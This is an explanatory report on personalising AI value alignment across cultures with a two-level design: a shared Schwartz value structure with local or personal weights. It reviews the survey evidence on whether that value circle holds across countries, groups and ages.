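# Aligning AI across cultures with a shared value structure and local priorities

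## What the two-level design proposes

AI alignment means getting AI systems to behave in line with human intentions and values. For language models, the systems behind chatbots, developers usually collect people's ratings of sample answers and train the model towards the answers that the raters prefer. Every user then gets the same pattern of behaviour. This works well for questions with a settled answer, but less well when someone asks whether to leave a marriage or how strictly to raise a child, because reasonable people weigh such things differently and the raters may resemble only some of them. In the method's early years, developers typically relied on fewer than 100 paid workers for these ratings, most of them in the United States, according to *Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023).

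One response to this is a two-level design. One level of the system is the same for everyone, and the other consists of weights that vary by place or by user. Weights are numbers that set how much each value counts when the system compares possible answers. The idea and its terms come from cross-cultural psychology.

### Values, priorities and structure

A basic value is a broad goal, such as security or independence, that guides a person across situations. This definition follows the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose paper *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (1994) distinguishes values from needs, such as thirst, and tastes, such as a liking for blue ties. Schwartz identifies ten basic values by the goal behind each and groups them into four broader categories, called higher-order values.

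| Higher-order value | General aim | Basic values |
|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | The good of others | Benevolence: the welfare of people one is close to. Universalism: tolerance and protection for all people and for nature |
| Openness to change | Independence and novelty | Self-direction: thinking and acting for oneself. Stimulation: excitement and challenge |
| Between openness and self-enhancement | Enjoyment | Hedonism: pleasure for oneself |
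| Self-enhancement | One's own success and standing | Achievement: success by the standards of one's society. Power: status and control over people or resources |
| Conservation | Order and continuity | Security: safety and stability. Tradition: respect for inherited customs and beliefs. Conformity: restraint of impulses that would upset others or break norms |

The table's rows follow the order of Schwartz's value circle, so the last row is next to the first. Neighbouring values are compatible. Benevolence and conformity, for instance, both involve behaving in ways that one's close group approves of. Opposite values conflict because acting on one tends to get in the way of the other. A person busy with their own success has less time for people who need help, and a person who accepts inherited customs has less room for novelty. Schwartz (2022) describes some conflicts between single values,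 such as power against universalism or tradition against hedonism, as near-universal.

The circle describes value structure, which is the pattern of compatibility and conflict among values, whatever their priorities. It leaves open value priorities, which are the relative importance that a person or group gives to each value. A soldier who puts security first and a painter who puts self-direction first have different priorities, yet both may find that the two values conflict.

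Surveys in dozens of countries suggest that the value structure is much the same nearly everywhere, although value priorities differ between countries and between people.

### The design as a formula

Suppose a system has several candidate answers to a question. For each answer *a* and each value *v* it estimates s(v, a), how far the answer serves the value, on a scale from 0 to 1. For each user *u* it also holds a weight w(v, u) on every value, and the weights add up to one. The score of an answer is then

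S(a, u) = Σ w(v, u) × s(v, a), summed over all values *v*.

The system first rejects every answer that breaks a fixed limit, a rule that no local or personal setting can change. It then compares the scores of the remaining answers and gives the best one.

The estimates s(v, a) and the filter belong to the shared level, and only the weights change from one user to the next. If all the candidates serve a value equally well and its weight stays the same, it adds the same amount to each score and doesn't affect the choice. Using a sum means assuming that a gain on one value can always make up for a loss on another.

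The filter handles cases where that assumption is unacceptable. Even if a developer expressed "do not deceive" as a very heavy weight on honesty, a large enough gain elsewhere would outweigh it. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue for constraints for this reason. In their scheme, an assistant pursues competence, meaning it tries to solve the user's actual problem, but it never trades factual accuracy, honesty or lawfulness for a better result. For example, it may draft a persuasive sales pitch but may not invent a customer's testimonial. If every candidate answer breaks a limit, it declines. They concede that a company must balance how strictly it enforces honesty and lawfulness against what customers will tolerate, so the limits are less strict in practice than as written.

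Researchers call the general aim steerable pluralism. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) defines it as faithful adaptation to a stated perspective, group, role or value. The paper adds that a changed output doesn't prove the model has adapted faithfully, since it can change its answer by relying on a stereotype. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) expresses the request as a list of values, each with a target strength, which is close to the formula above.

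The closest working version with personal weights comes from Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*. They use a 57-item questionnaire and a later version of Schwartz's theory, which has 19 finer values. They subtract each person's average rating from that person's ratings (centering), so a positive score marks a value the person rates above their own average. A language model then rates each value's relevance to the question as 0, 0.5 or 1. The system multiplies relevance by priority and steers its answer towards the two values with the highest products. It therefore applies the weights before writing an answer, whereas the formula above applies them to finished answers.

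### What the circle adds to a list of weights

The sum described so far works with any list of values and any weights, so it doesn't require a circle. But because the weights add up to one, a list of four values leaves three numbers to find for each user, and a list of nineteen leaves eighteen. A plain list also treats every combination of weights as equally likely, though if the circle is right, few people put both openness and conservation at the top and everything else at the bottom.

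Now suppose that a user's weights follow the circle. Give each higher-order value an angle θ: self-transcendence 0°, openness 90°, self-enhancement 180°, conservation 270°. Let φ be the direction in which the user's priorities point. Then set

w = 0.25 + 0.15 cos(θ − φ).

The cosine is 1 for a value exactly in the user's direction, 0 for one at a right angle to it and −1 for one in the opposite direction, so the weights range from 0.40 to 0.10. They always add up to one because the cosines of four evenly spaced angles sum to zero. The even spacing and the figure of 0.15 are simplifications for illustration. A larger figure would represent people with more lopsided priorities.

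A single direction, φ, fixes all four weights. If a user gives openness a weight of 0.36, conservation must get 0.14, so there is no need to ask about tradition. One known weight generally leaves two possible directions, and the weight of a neighbouring value determines which is correct. Real systems would have to rely on noisy choices or questionnaire answers, so they would need more than two observations, but still only a few.

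Psychologists have tried placing people on the circle in this way. Huismans and van Schuur (2010), in *Taking Advantage of the Circular Structure of Human Values*, marked each student in a first-year class as above or below the class average on each of the ten values, then took the middle of the above-average stretch as the student's position. They could place 246 of 268 students, or 92%. The rest had patterns too scattered for a single position. Religiosity varied with position in the wave that the circle predicts, highest around tradition and lowest around hedonism, though the wave accounted for only 18% of the differences between students. Hanel, Zacharopoulos and colleagues, in *Detecting sinusoidal patterns from circumplex models of psychological constructs*, developed an index of how well data fit such a wave, and they report adequate to very good results on European survey data.

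Those waves describe how values relate to something outside them, such as religiosity. To assume that one person's own weights also form a wave, the circle must hold within individuals as well as across a population. Daniel, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *Value incoherence precedes value change*, summarise research that finds roughly the expected structure within individual adults. They also followed 7,126 children and adolescents in 13 samples. Those whose ratings fitted the circle badly at the start tended to change their priorities more afterwards. For young users whose ratings fit badly, φ would be a poor summary and would soon be out of date.

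Knowing which goals conflict also shows a developer where users need a choice. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, studied qualities of answers, such as correctness and brevity, rather than basic values, and trained models on two qualities at a time, varying the weight given to each. In data with human ratings, helpfulness and correctness favoured different answers in under 3% of pairs of answers, and training improved both qualities at every weight tried. Helpfulness and brevity disagreed in 77% of pairs, and the models had to give up some of one for the other. Forecasts based on these disagreements failed on data that an AI had rated, where length and repetition distorted the later scoring.

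### A worked example

Suppose two users, one with φ = 45° and one with φ = 315°, ask whether to take a job abroad or stay near ageing parents. The system holds weights for each user and estimates how far each answer serves the four higher-order values as follows.

| | Self-transcendence | Openness | Self-enhancement | Conservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Go" serves it | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
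| "Stay" serves it | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Weight at φ = 45° | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Weight at φ = 315° | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.36 |

For the user at 45°, halfway between self-transcendence and openness, "go" scores higher than "stay", at about 0.56 to 0.48. For the user at 315°, halfway between conservation and self-transcendence, "stay" scores higher, at about 0.63 to 0.41. Both users give the same weight to the good of others, but the first also values independence, while the second also values continuity.

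With these numbers, the advice is "go" for any φ between about 27° and 218°. The user at 45° is only 18° from the point where the advice flips, so a modest measurement error would reverse it. A careful system would treat that case as nearly a tie and present both sides. The user at 315° is 72° from the nearest such point. A user who has stayed home in a similar case probably lies outside the "go" range, which rules out about half the circle, so a few choices can reveal a lot about a user's φ.

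The estimates of how well each option serves each value are open to cultural dispute, as the weights are. For self-transcendence, "stay" is rated 0.7 and "go" 0.3, on the assumption that staying serves other people better. Where emigrants commonly send money home to support their parents, "go" might serve self-transcendence just as well. If it were also rated 0.7, its score for the second user would rise from 0.41 to 0.55, still short of "stay" but much closer. Poole and Jahanbakhsh acknowledge a related weakness in their own system, which uses one classifier for everybody even though the same situation may call up different values in different people.

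### What "shared" can mean, and whose weights

At minimum, a shared value structure is a shared vocabulary. The system describes every user in terms of the same values but makes no claim about how those values relate. *VALUEFLOW* uses both Schwartz's values and moral foundations, a different list that includes fairness, and treats each as a set of coordinates. *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does without even a shared vocabulary. Each culture has its own weighted guidelines, and two models representing the cultures bargain until neither can do better by shifting its emphasis. Each side tries to keep its core principles and gives way on lesser ones. That procedure suits two parties who need a common position, whereas a two-level design leaves users with different answers.

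A stronger claim is that the relations between values are shared, so that the same values support or oppose each other for everyone. Only this claim justifies using the cosine, and it is an empirical claim that the psychologists could be wrong about.

Shared fixed limits, by contrast, are moral, legal or commercial decisions, such as the OpenAI rules that local settings cannot change, and the circle provides no support for them. Surveys can show that power and universalism conflict, but not that an assistant must refuse to forge a document. Limits can also be fixed without being shared across borders. In 2023, Kirk and colleagues proposed three tiers: national or supranational restrictions that no lower tier can alter, then further rules from the provider, then the user's own settings. Under that scheme, users in different countries could face different immovable limits.

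A separate question is whose weights the system should use. Country weights are the simplest to obtain, because a survey average is enough and the system only needs to know where the user lives. But an average may describe hardly anyone. Wu and Bodhwani give an invented example of two equal-sized groups, in which 80% of one group and 20% of the other prefer option A. A model that swaps the two groups' preferences still reproduces the national figure of 50% exactly, but is badly wrong about both groups.

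Community weights reflect a group with a common way of life, which may be smaller than a country or extend across borders. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) argues for the community level because personal preferences alone cannot settle what is appropriate when relationships and shared expectations are at stake. The care of ageing parents is one such matter. A community's expectations can differ from its members' own views, so the study asked participants about each separately. Anyone setting community weights must choose which of the two to use.

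With personal weights, a model doesn't have to guess a person's values from their group, and such guesses seem to be worth little. When Poole and Jahanbakhsh gave a model a user's age, gender, politics and ethnicity, its answers matched the user's values no better than with no information. But personal weights require a profile of each user's values. Poole and Jahanbakhsh regard informed and revocable consent as a condition of using such profiles, and warn that anyone who can match advice to a person's values can also use the match to persuade that person.

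### The claims behind the design

The design depends on four claims, one of which is that the value structure is stable across countries. If security and self-direction conflict in one country but go together in another, the same φ describes different kinds of people in each, and the design loses its advantage over a plain list of weights.

The design also assumes that somebody can measure the weights, which there is already reason to doubt. Yao and colleagues gave value questionnaires to more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore and also asked them to rank the values that mattered in concrete situations. A person's questionnaire answers predicted which of two values they would rank higher in a given situation about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Priorities also shifted with the subject. Averaged over the four cultures, people ranked conformity above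 self-direction on questions of law and rights, but ranked self-direction well above conformity on personal life choices. A system might therefore need a separate φ for each topic, and the circle would lose much of the simplicity that made it attractive.

The design also requires that a model can be adjusted in this way, and results from Poole and Jahanbakhsh suggest that it can, up to a point. They measured how well the ranking of values in an answer matched the user's own ranking, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. An unadjusted model scored 0.13. It scored 0.29 when shown the user's whole profile, 0.37 when given only the values relevant to the question, and 0.52 when that second prompt was combined with additional training for particular values. Another model made most of these measurements. Human readers noticed a smaller change in the prompted model's answers, rating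 the values it was meant to stress 0.19 points higher on a six-point scale. The match was poorest for users who put self-enhancement first, possibly because the model's cautious and helpful habits conflict with that value. As long as this gap remains, users do not fully control how the model weighs values.

The remaining claim is that adjusting a model in this way is justified. Surveys and experiments can't establish this alone, because showing that people in some place hold certain priorities doesn't show that a machine should act on them. Kazeev and Phan give the example of bribery. Where informal payments are an ordinary way of getting things done, an assistant tuned to local preferences would come under pressure to help people arrange them. Kazeev and Phan would allow local variation on many value trade-offs but not on bribery. A two-level design can do the same by setting a fixed limit,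 but someone then has to decide which local practices it prohibits.

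## The value circle, from 20 countries to 49 cultural groups

Psychologists have tested whether the value structure is stable across countries for more than thirty years. *Universals in the content and structure of values* (Schwartz, 1992) used data from 20 countries. Two years later, Schwartz had 97 samples from 44 countries. The largest test of the current questionnaire covers 49 cultural groups. In most of these samples, openness to change opposes conservation, and self-enhancement opposes self-transcendence. The order of the individual values around the circle varies more. Researchers have tested few people outside literate, schooled populations.

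### Three requirements of human life

Milton Rokeach, the American psychologist whose 1973 survey Schwartz built on, collected values from the literature, from interviews in Michigan and from words for personality traits, then cut them to 36 that overlapped as little as possible. Schwartz started instead from three requirements that every person and society must meet. People have biological needs, they have to coordinate with one another, and their groups have to survive and run smoothly. In his account, values are these requirements turned into goals that people can name and discuss. Most of the ten basic values serve more than one requirement.

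| Requirement | Values that Schwartz derives from it |
|---|---|
| Biological needs of individuals | Hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, security |
| Social coordination | Power, achievement, self-direction, benevolence, conformity, security |
| Group survival | Power, achievement, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity, security |

Conformity, for example, comes from the need for coordination and group survival, because interactions break down if nobody restrains impulses that hurt others. Self-direction comes from the individual's need for mastery and for independence when dealing with others. Universalism depends partly on circumstances, and Schwartz thinks it emerges when people meet outsiders, see that their groups depend on each other and notice that natural resources are scarce.

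The same line of research had already produced a shorter list. *Toward a Theory of the Universal Content and Structure of Values* reports the same seven types of value in Australia, Finland, Hong Kong, Spain and the United States as in earlier samples from Germany and Israel. The derivation gives a reason to expect each value in any society, but another researcher could start from the same three requirements and divide the goals differently. In 1992 Schwartz called his division arbitrary and open to revision. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) took up that remark and split the ten values into 19. It treats values as a continuum, like colours on a colour wheel, which a researcher may cut into four, ten or 19 pieces.

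Values are next to each other on the wheel because they share a motive. Power is next to achievement because both involve seeking social superiority, and next to security because controlling people and resources is also a way to guard against uncertainty. On the first average map, tradition lay in the same direction as conformity but further from the centre. Schwartz had not predicted this and changed the theory to fit.

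### Two ways of asking

The older questionnaire, the Schwartz Value Survey, lists 56 abstract values, such as "social justice" or "ambitious", each with a short explanation. Respondents first pick their most and least important values to anchor the scale. They rate each value as a guiding principle in their lives, from 7 (supreme importance) to 0 (no importance), or −1 if it is opposed to their values. The −1 matters in cross-cultural work because people in one culture may reject a goal that people in another admire. Schwartz chose ratings over rankings partly because two values can be equally important to someone.

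This worked less well with adolescents and with people who had little schooling. Schwartz therefore developed the Portrait Values Questionnaire, in which respondents read short descriptions of people and rate how similar each person is to them. One portrait in a 21-item version measures stimulation by describing a woman who likes surprises and looks for new things to do. Respondents receive portraits of their own gender, and the word "value" never appears. The current version has 57 portraits, three for each of the 19 values, and six possible answers. Four answers express degrees of similarity and two express dissimilarity, because most people think well of most values.

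In both questionnaires, people who rate one value highly tend to rate the others highly too. In the 56-value survey, more than 80% of the correlations between values were typically positive. Even universalism and security, which the theory places on opposing sides of the circle, showed weak positive correlations. These turned negative once Schwartz adjusted for each person's general tendency to rate high or low. The conflicts on the circle are therefore about relative importance. A person can call both universalism and security important, but people who rate universalism well above their own average tend to rate security below that average.

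Centering produces some negative correlation by arithmetic alone, because each person's centered scores must sum to zero. With 19 values that vary equally, the average correlation is −1/18, or about −0.06. This effect is too small to create strong oppositions, and it doesn't determine which values oppose each other.

### From answers to a map

To test the circle in one group, researchers first correlate the ratings of every pair of values across the people in it. They then treat the correlations as distances, so that values with a high positive correlation lie close together and values with a negative one lie far apart. One standard conversion is

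d = √(2(1 − r)),

where r is the correlation and d the distance. The distance is 0 when r = 1, about 1.41 when r = 0 and 2 when r = −1. Suppose that neighbouring higher-order values have a correlation of 0 and opposite ones a correlation of −1. The four distances between neighbours are then 1.41 and the two between opposites are 2, which are the sides and diagonals of a square whose corners lie on a circle. Real correlations are much weaker than this, so real maps are less regular.

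With 19 values there are 171 distances between pairs, and no flat map can reproduce them all exactly. Multidimensional scaling finds the best compromise by moving the points until the distances on the map match the target distances as closely as possible. Schwartz's 1994 study used a looser form, which aims to preserve only the order of the distances from shortest to longest. The program does not use the theory's predictions about which values are neighbours, so a circle in the predicted order is evidence for the theory.

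In 1994 Schwartz compared the maps with the theory partly by eye. At least two judges drew boundaries around clusters of points on each map. Schwartz had judged beforehand which items could express each of the ten values. A cluster counted as one of those values if at least 70% of its items were ones that could express it. He then counted the "moves", or swaps of neighbours, needed to put the ten values into the predicted order. For example, a map needed one move if hedonism lay between stimulation and self-direction and everything else was in place.

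Later studies compare the maps numerically. A map made in this way has no north, since turning it or flipping it over leaves every distance the same, so researchers first rotate each group's map until it lies as closely as possible on a common target map. For each of the two dimensions they then calculate Tucker's coefficient of congruence,

C = Σxy / √(Σx² × Σy²),

where x is a value's coordinate on the group's map, y is its coordinate on the target, and the sums run over all values. C is 1 if the two sets of coordinates are proportional. Researchers usually accept anything above 0.90 as a match and treat anything below 0.85 as a clear mismatch.

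### The 97 samples of 1994

Schwartz's data came from 25,863 people surveyed between 1988 and 1993. Of the 97 samples, 41 were of schoolteachers and 42 of university students. When he averaged the first 36 samples, each of the ten values formed its own region, in the predicted order. But averaging removes each culture's peculiarities along with random noise, so the separate maps are a harder test.

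The two broad oppositions appeared in nearly all of the 97 samples. Openness opposed conservation in 96, and self-enhancement opposed self-transcendence in 94. The individual values were less distinct, with all ten occupying their own regions in only 29% of samples. Most of the failures came from neighbouring values overlapping, as one would expect on a continuum. The share rises to 84% if a region shared by two neighbours also counts.

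The median sample needed 1.7 moves to reach the predicted order, and ten samples needed none. All but one sample needed fewer than seven moves, which would happen less than 5% of the time with a random order. But this benchmark is lenient, because a sample that needs six moves meets it and is still far from the predicted order. European and other Western samples fitted somewhat better than those from the Far East and South America, although every region had some close matches. Schwartz concluded that the two broad oppositions are nearly universal, but not the precise order of the ten values.

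This favours the simple version of a two-level design, with four weights. A system that relies on the order of neighbouring values, such as conformity and tradition, assumes that the order holds in every group, which even the theory's author doesn't claim.

### Nineteen values in 49 groups

The 2012 revision kept the circle but divided it into narrower values. Schwartz and his co-authors split security in two, for instance, because in Italy, Spain and Germany concern for the stability of society strongly predicted a belief that immigration does harm, while concern for one's own safety didn't predict it at all. They also added face, the protection of one's public image, on the boundary between self-enhancement and conservation, and humility on the boundary between conservation and self-transcendence. They tested the scheme on 6,059 people in ten countries and largely found the predicted order.

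Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021) then compiled data from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups, which local researchers had gathered between 2017 and 2020 for their own projects. Some countries supplied more than one group, such as Jewish and Arab Israelis or French and German speakers in Switzerland. The 57-portrait questionnaire was used in 32 language versions. Translators put it into each language, others translated it back into English, and Schwartz compared the English versions before approving each translation.

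They first checked reliability, meaning how strongly answers to statements about the same value correlate. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha, which normally runs from 0 to 1. All four higher-order values scored above 0.70 in every group. The 19 narrow values averaged 0.70, and 15 of them passed a lower threshold of 0.60 in at least 41 groups. Achievement passed it in 27 groups, personal security in 16 and humility in only four. A low score isn't surprising with three statements per value, but a system that gave each user a separate weight for humility would be relying mostly on noise.

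When Schwartz and Cieciuch pooled the 49 groups with equal weight, the 19 values appeared around the map in exactly the predicted order. Their spacing, which the theory does not specify, was uneven. Values within the same higher-order group clustered together, and societal security lay closer to the centre than the rest because it correlated more positively with universalism than expected from the theory.

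They then compared each group with the pooled map. The map's horizontal dimension separates values with a personal focus (openness and self-enhancement) from those with a social focus (self-transcendence and conservation). All 49 groups matched on this dimension, with a mean congruence of 0.964. The vertical dimension separates growth (openness and self-transcendence) from self-protection (self-enhancement and conservation), and its mean congruence was 0.930. On this dimension, 40 groups matched according to the paper's text, or 41 according to its summary table. The groups that fell short in the table were Costa Rica, Ecuador, Ghana, Indonesia, Israeli Arabs, the Philippines, South Korea and Turkey, but only Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines were below 0.85. Congruence on the vertical dimension tended to be higher in more developed countries.

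In the formula, the horizontal dimension runs from φ = 135° to 315° and the vertical one from 45° to 225°. In a group that matches only on the horizontal dimension, a system could use the circle to distinguish users with personal goals from users with social ones. But it couldn't safely assume that a user at 45°, who cares about independence and the good of others, is the opposite of one at 225°, who cares about success and security.

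The results also depend heavily on the questionnaire. Schwartz and Cieciuch cite Ronald Fischer's similar analysis of 53 samples of teachers who answered the older survey of abstract values. Average congruence with the overall structure was 0.525, compared with 0.953 for the same ten values in the new data. They take this as proof that the new questionnaire is better, which is probably right. The low congruence also means that the older survey, which produced the 1992 and 1994 results, gives a much rougher picture of individual groups than its average map suggests.

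### Whether the questions mean the same everywhere

Two groups can produce similar maps even if they understand some statements differently. Measurement invariance is evidence that a questionnaire works the same way in each group. Researchers test for it in three increasingly strict steps.

Suppose three statements measure tradition, and T stands for a person's actual attachment to it. In country A, people with attachment T give each statement an average rating of 2 + 0.8T. Configural invariance holds if the same three statements also measure tradition in country B. It fails if, in B, answers to one of them, about religious holidays, depend on conformity instead. Metric invariance requires that the multiplier, 0.8, also be the same. If it were 0.4 in B, the same difference in attachment would produce only half the difference in ratings.

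Scalar invariance also requires the starting point, 2, to be the same in both countries. Suppose that shops and offices in B close on religious holidays and nearly everyone observes them, so the statement about holidays starts at 3 there. People with T = 2 then average 3.6 on each of the three statements in A. In B they average 4.6 on the holiday statement and 3.6 on the other two, or 3.9 overall. B looks more traditional although its people are no more attached to tradition. Researchers can still compare how tradition relates to other things in the two countries, but comparing the two averages would mislead them or anyone using the averages to set weights by country.

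Schwartz and Cieciuch ran these tests on each higher-order value in turn. At each step they added a requirement to the model and checked how well it reproduced the data. One measure was the comparative fit index, on which 1 is a perfect fit and 0.90 was the minimum they accepted. A drop of more than about 0.01 in this index from one step to the next counts as failure.

| Higher-order value | Configural | Metric | Scalar |
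|---|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | 0.953 | 0.947 | 0.877 |
| Openness to change | 0.941 | 0.930 | 0.823 |
| Conservation | 0.940 | 0.933 | 0.865 |
| Self-enhancement | 0.941 | 0.923 | 0.803 |

Schwartz and Cieciuch found configural and metric invariance for the first three, though openness was right at the limit for metric invariance. Self-enhancement failed the configural step on a second measure of fit. It passed once they allowed two pairs of similar statements, such as having ambitions and being successful, to correlate more strongly than the model required, but it then narrowly missed the metric standard. None of the four reached scalar invariance. Schwartz and Cieciuch had not expected them to, because studies of many groups rarely meet that standard, and they suggest that smaller sets of countries might.

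These results come from separate tests of each higher-order value, so they concern only what the statements mean. The evidence for how the values conflict comes from the maps.

### A larger sample from China

China was one of the 49 groups, with 1,201 people. In *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave the same questionnaire to 9,590 people aged 11 to 60. They recount mixed results from earlier research. In a reanalysis, five of six Chinese samples fitted the circle rather poorly, but the circle then appeared clearly in a study of 10,652 students.

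The two main oppositions held in the new sample, but some of the narrower values were not where the theory puts them. Benevolence has two parts, being a reliable member of one's group and caring for the group's members. These lay on opposite sides of the circle, with reliability between self-enhancement and conservation. Both kinds of security lay close to universalism. Wang and colleagues explain that in Chinese culture people need to be trustworthy to succeed, as well as having a duty to be, and that they see their own safety as part of everyone's.

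The evidence for a distinctly Chinese pattern is uneven. Reliability for the dependability statements was only 0.55, so some of their displacement could be noise. The statements about societal security were more consistent, at 0.80, but societal security had already leaned towards universalism in the pooled data from 49 groups, so that part of the pattern is not especially Chinese. If dependability's displacement is real, a system that counts dependability as self-transcendence would misread many Chinese users. Someone who values being dependable might be ambitious or rule-abiding rather than devoted to others.

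Age also made a difference. Wang and colleagues compared each age group with the map for the whole sample, and people aged 51 to 60 scored just 0.78 and 0.48 on the two dimensions. The breakdown by age and sex included only 91 people in this age group, and more than half of those counted were under 18, so the whole-sample map mostly reflected young people's values. Wang and colleagues mention two possible explanations, the small number of people aged 51 to 60 and the Cultural Revolution, which this generation lived through as children.

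### Who took part, and what the target can hide

Most of the 49 groups were convenience samples, meaning people the researchers could easily reach. In 19 of them the average age was below 25. Two groups came from sub-Saharan Africa, 400 people in Ghana and 490 in South Africa, and both answered in English. Schwartz acknowledged in 1994 that his test covered only contemporary literate cultures, and a written questionnaire can't cover much beyond those.

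Schwartz and Cieciuch argue that their haphazard mixture of samples made the test harder, since differences in age, language and procedure ought to blur any common pattern. This argument is fair for age and procedure, but it doesn't address something nearly all the participants shared, such as years of schooling, which teaches people to think about themselves in abstract terms. If schooling helps to produce the circle, students in Peru and Vietnam would share it even if other people in those countries did not.

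The comparison is also somewhat circular, because the target map came from the same 49 groups that Schwartz and Cieciuch compared with it. They chose this target because the theory specifies only the order of the values, and any map with exact positions would have added assumptions. Each group supplied only about a fiftieth of the target, so no group was compared mainly with itself. The larger worry is that almost half of the groups are European. Congruence measures how close a group is to the average across the groups, so a group can score low because it departs from a largely European pattern, even if its own pattern is coherent.

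### Whether the list is complete

A shared vocabulary of values can't express values it leaves out. Schwartz claimed in 1992 that the ten values cover virtually every type of value that people consider at least moderately important.

de Wet, Wetzelhütter and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the Relative Comprehensiveness of Schwartz's Ten Value Types*, checked this against Rokeach's older list. They gave 453 social science students in Austria, Nigeria and South Africa the 21-item portrait questionnaire and all but one of Rokeach's 36 values, leaving out "salvation" as too closely tied to Protestant Christianity. They used factor analysis, which looks for groups of items whose ratings rise and fall together. It gave them 15 such groups across the two questionnaires, which a second round of analysis reduced to five. One of the five drew only on Rokeach's items, including self-respect, wisdom,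 and being broadminded, independent, imaginative and courageous. Another drew only on Schwartz's, so neither list fully covered the other.

The result is weaker than it sounds. The 21 portraits include a woman who likes to be creative, one who makes her own decisions and one who listens to people different from herself, and these are close to Rokeach's "imaginative", "independent" and "broadminded". The items may have separated because of their format, since students rated how important Rokeach's words were but how similar they were to the people in Schwartz's portraits. De Wet and colleagues expect that the longer questionnaires would cover all six values, and they warn against generalising from students in three countries. In *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey*, Smallenbroek, Leijen and colleagues build measures of Schwartz's values from Rokeach's items,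 which would be impossible if the lists had little in common. Even if Schwartz's list covered all of Rokeach's, that wouldn't show that it covers values worldwide, because Rokeach collected much of his list in the United States.

Schwartz says that nobody can definitively test whether his list of basic values is complete. His main evidence comes from local researchers, whom he invited to add values they thought were missing. *Basic Human Values* reports that researchers in 18 countries did so and that no additional basic value emerged. For example, "chastity" grouped with tradition and "clever" with achievement. Schwartz also redrew the maps without any of the items for one higher-order value, and a gap appeared where that value had been. Because the full maps had no such gaps, he inferred that nothing major was missing.

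Both checks have a weakness. Multidimensional scaling has to put every item somewhere, so a new value will always land near an old one. A value unrelated to all the others would tend to fall near the middle, without leaving a gap at the edge. The researchers who added values had the 56 values in front of them, and they might have produced a different list if they had started from interviews in their own languages.

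Schwartz considered an eleventh value, spirituality, the goal of finding meaning in life. He left it out because it was not reliable across cultures: it formed a separate region in only 42% of the 1994 samples, even under a relaxed criterion. That rule is sensible for a theory of what all cultures share, but it means the list can omit a value that is distinct and important in some places. Reweighting the ten values can't express spirituality in a community that treats it as a separate goal, so the local level of a two-level design would also need to be able to add values.

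## A reanalysis of 104 countries: where the structure changes

A map of the value circle shows which pairs of values correlate more positively than others, but neighbouring values may still correlate negatively. The same distance on the map can represent a correlation of 0.3 in one country and −0.2 in another, depending on how the remaining pairs correlate there. A system that fills in a user's missing weights needs the correlations themselves, because it must estimate whether someone who cares about openness cares more or less than average about success.

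*Relations Among Higher Order Values Around the World* (Rudnev, Magun and Schwartz, 2018) calculated these correlations for 104 countries. The two main oppositions held in every sample. Correlations between neighbouring higher-order values were far less regular, and their pattern differed between richer and poorer countries.

### Six correlations in 376 samples

The data came from 466,047 people in ten surveys. Six were rounds of the European Social Survey between 2002 and 2012, in which nationally representative samples answered the 21-portrait questionnaire. Two were collections of samples, one of schoolteachers and one of students, that used Schwartz's older survey of abstract values. The other two were waves of the World Values Survey. Each wave covered 52 countries but used only ten portraits, one per basic value, so Rudnev and colleagues looked only for general trends in those data.

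The reanalysis averaged each person's ratings into four scores, one for each higher-order value, centered them, and correlated them separately within every sample. Combining people from different countries first could have produced misleading correlations. If people in one country rate openness high and conservation low, and people in another do the reverse, the combined data will show a negative correlation even if the two values are unrelated within both countries. The reanalysis then pooled the 376 sets of results with a random-effects model, a method of averaging that allows for real differences between samples, and gave populous countries no extra weight.

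| Pair | Relation on the circle | Pooled correlation | Range across samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness and conservation | Opposites | −0.73 | −0.86 to −0.45 |
| Self-transcendence and self-enhancement | Opposites | −0.56 | −0.76 to −0.26 |
| Openness and self-enhancement | Neighbours with a personal focus | 0.09 | −0.36 to 0.60 |
| Conservation and self-transcendence | Neighbours with a social focus | 0.08 | −0.45 to 0.55 |
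| Openness and self-transcendence | Neighbours that express growth | −0.41 | −0.72 to 0.08 (with the pair below) |
| Conservation and self-enhancement | Neighbours that express self-protection | −0.41 | −0.72 to 0.08 (with the pair above) |

Neighbouring pairs that share a personal or a social focus were slightly positively correlated on average, while the growth and self-protection pairs were negatively correlated in 375 of the 376 samples. If the circle were perfectly round, all four neighbouring pairs would correlate equally.

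The personal and social pairs also varied most between countries. In the 2012 round of the European Social Survey, openness and self-enhancement correlated positively in 14 of 29 countries. Rudnev points out in *Relations between values vary with economic development* that the correlation was negative in France and strongly positive in Slovakia. The correlations also varied with the questionnaire. Conservation and self-transcendence correlated positively in the European surveys, but at −0.07 among the teachers and −0.02 among the students who answered the older survey.

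### What centering does to four scores

The negative correlation that centering creates by arithmetic alone is tiny with 19 values, but with four it is large.

Suppose that a person's four scores are unrelated and have the same variance, σ². Their mean then has a variance of σ²/4, and each score has a covariance of σ²/4 with the mean. Subtracting the mean from every score gives

variance of a centered score = σ² − 2(σ²/4) + σ²/4 = 3σ²/4

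covariance of two centered scores = 0 − σ²/4 − σ²/4 + σ²/4 = −σ²/4

correlation = (−σ²/4) / (3σ²/4) = −1/3.

For *m* scores the answer is −1/(*m* − 1). Clemans (1966) proved this in *An Analytical and Empirical Examination of Some Properties of Ipsative Measures*, and also proved that the answer stays the same if the original scores all correlate equally with one another. Four values that all rise and fall together would therefore appear to be in mild conflict.

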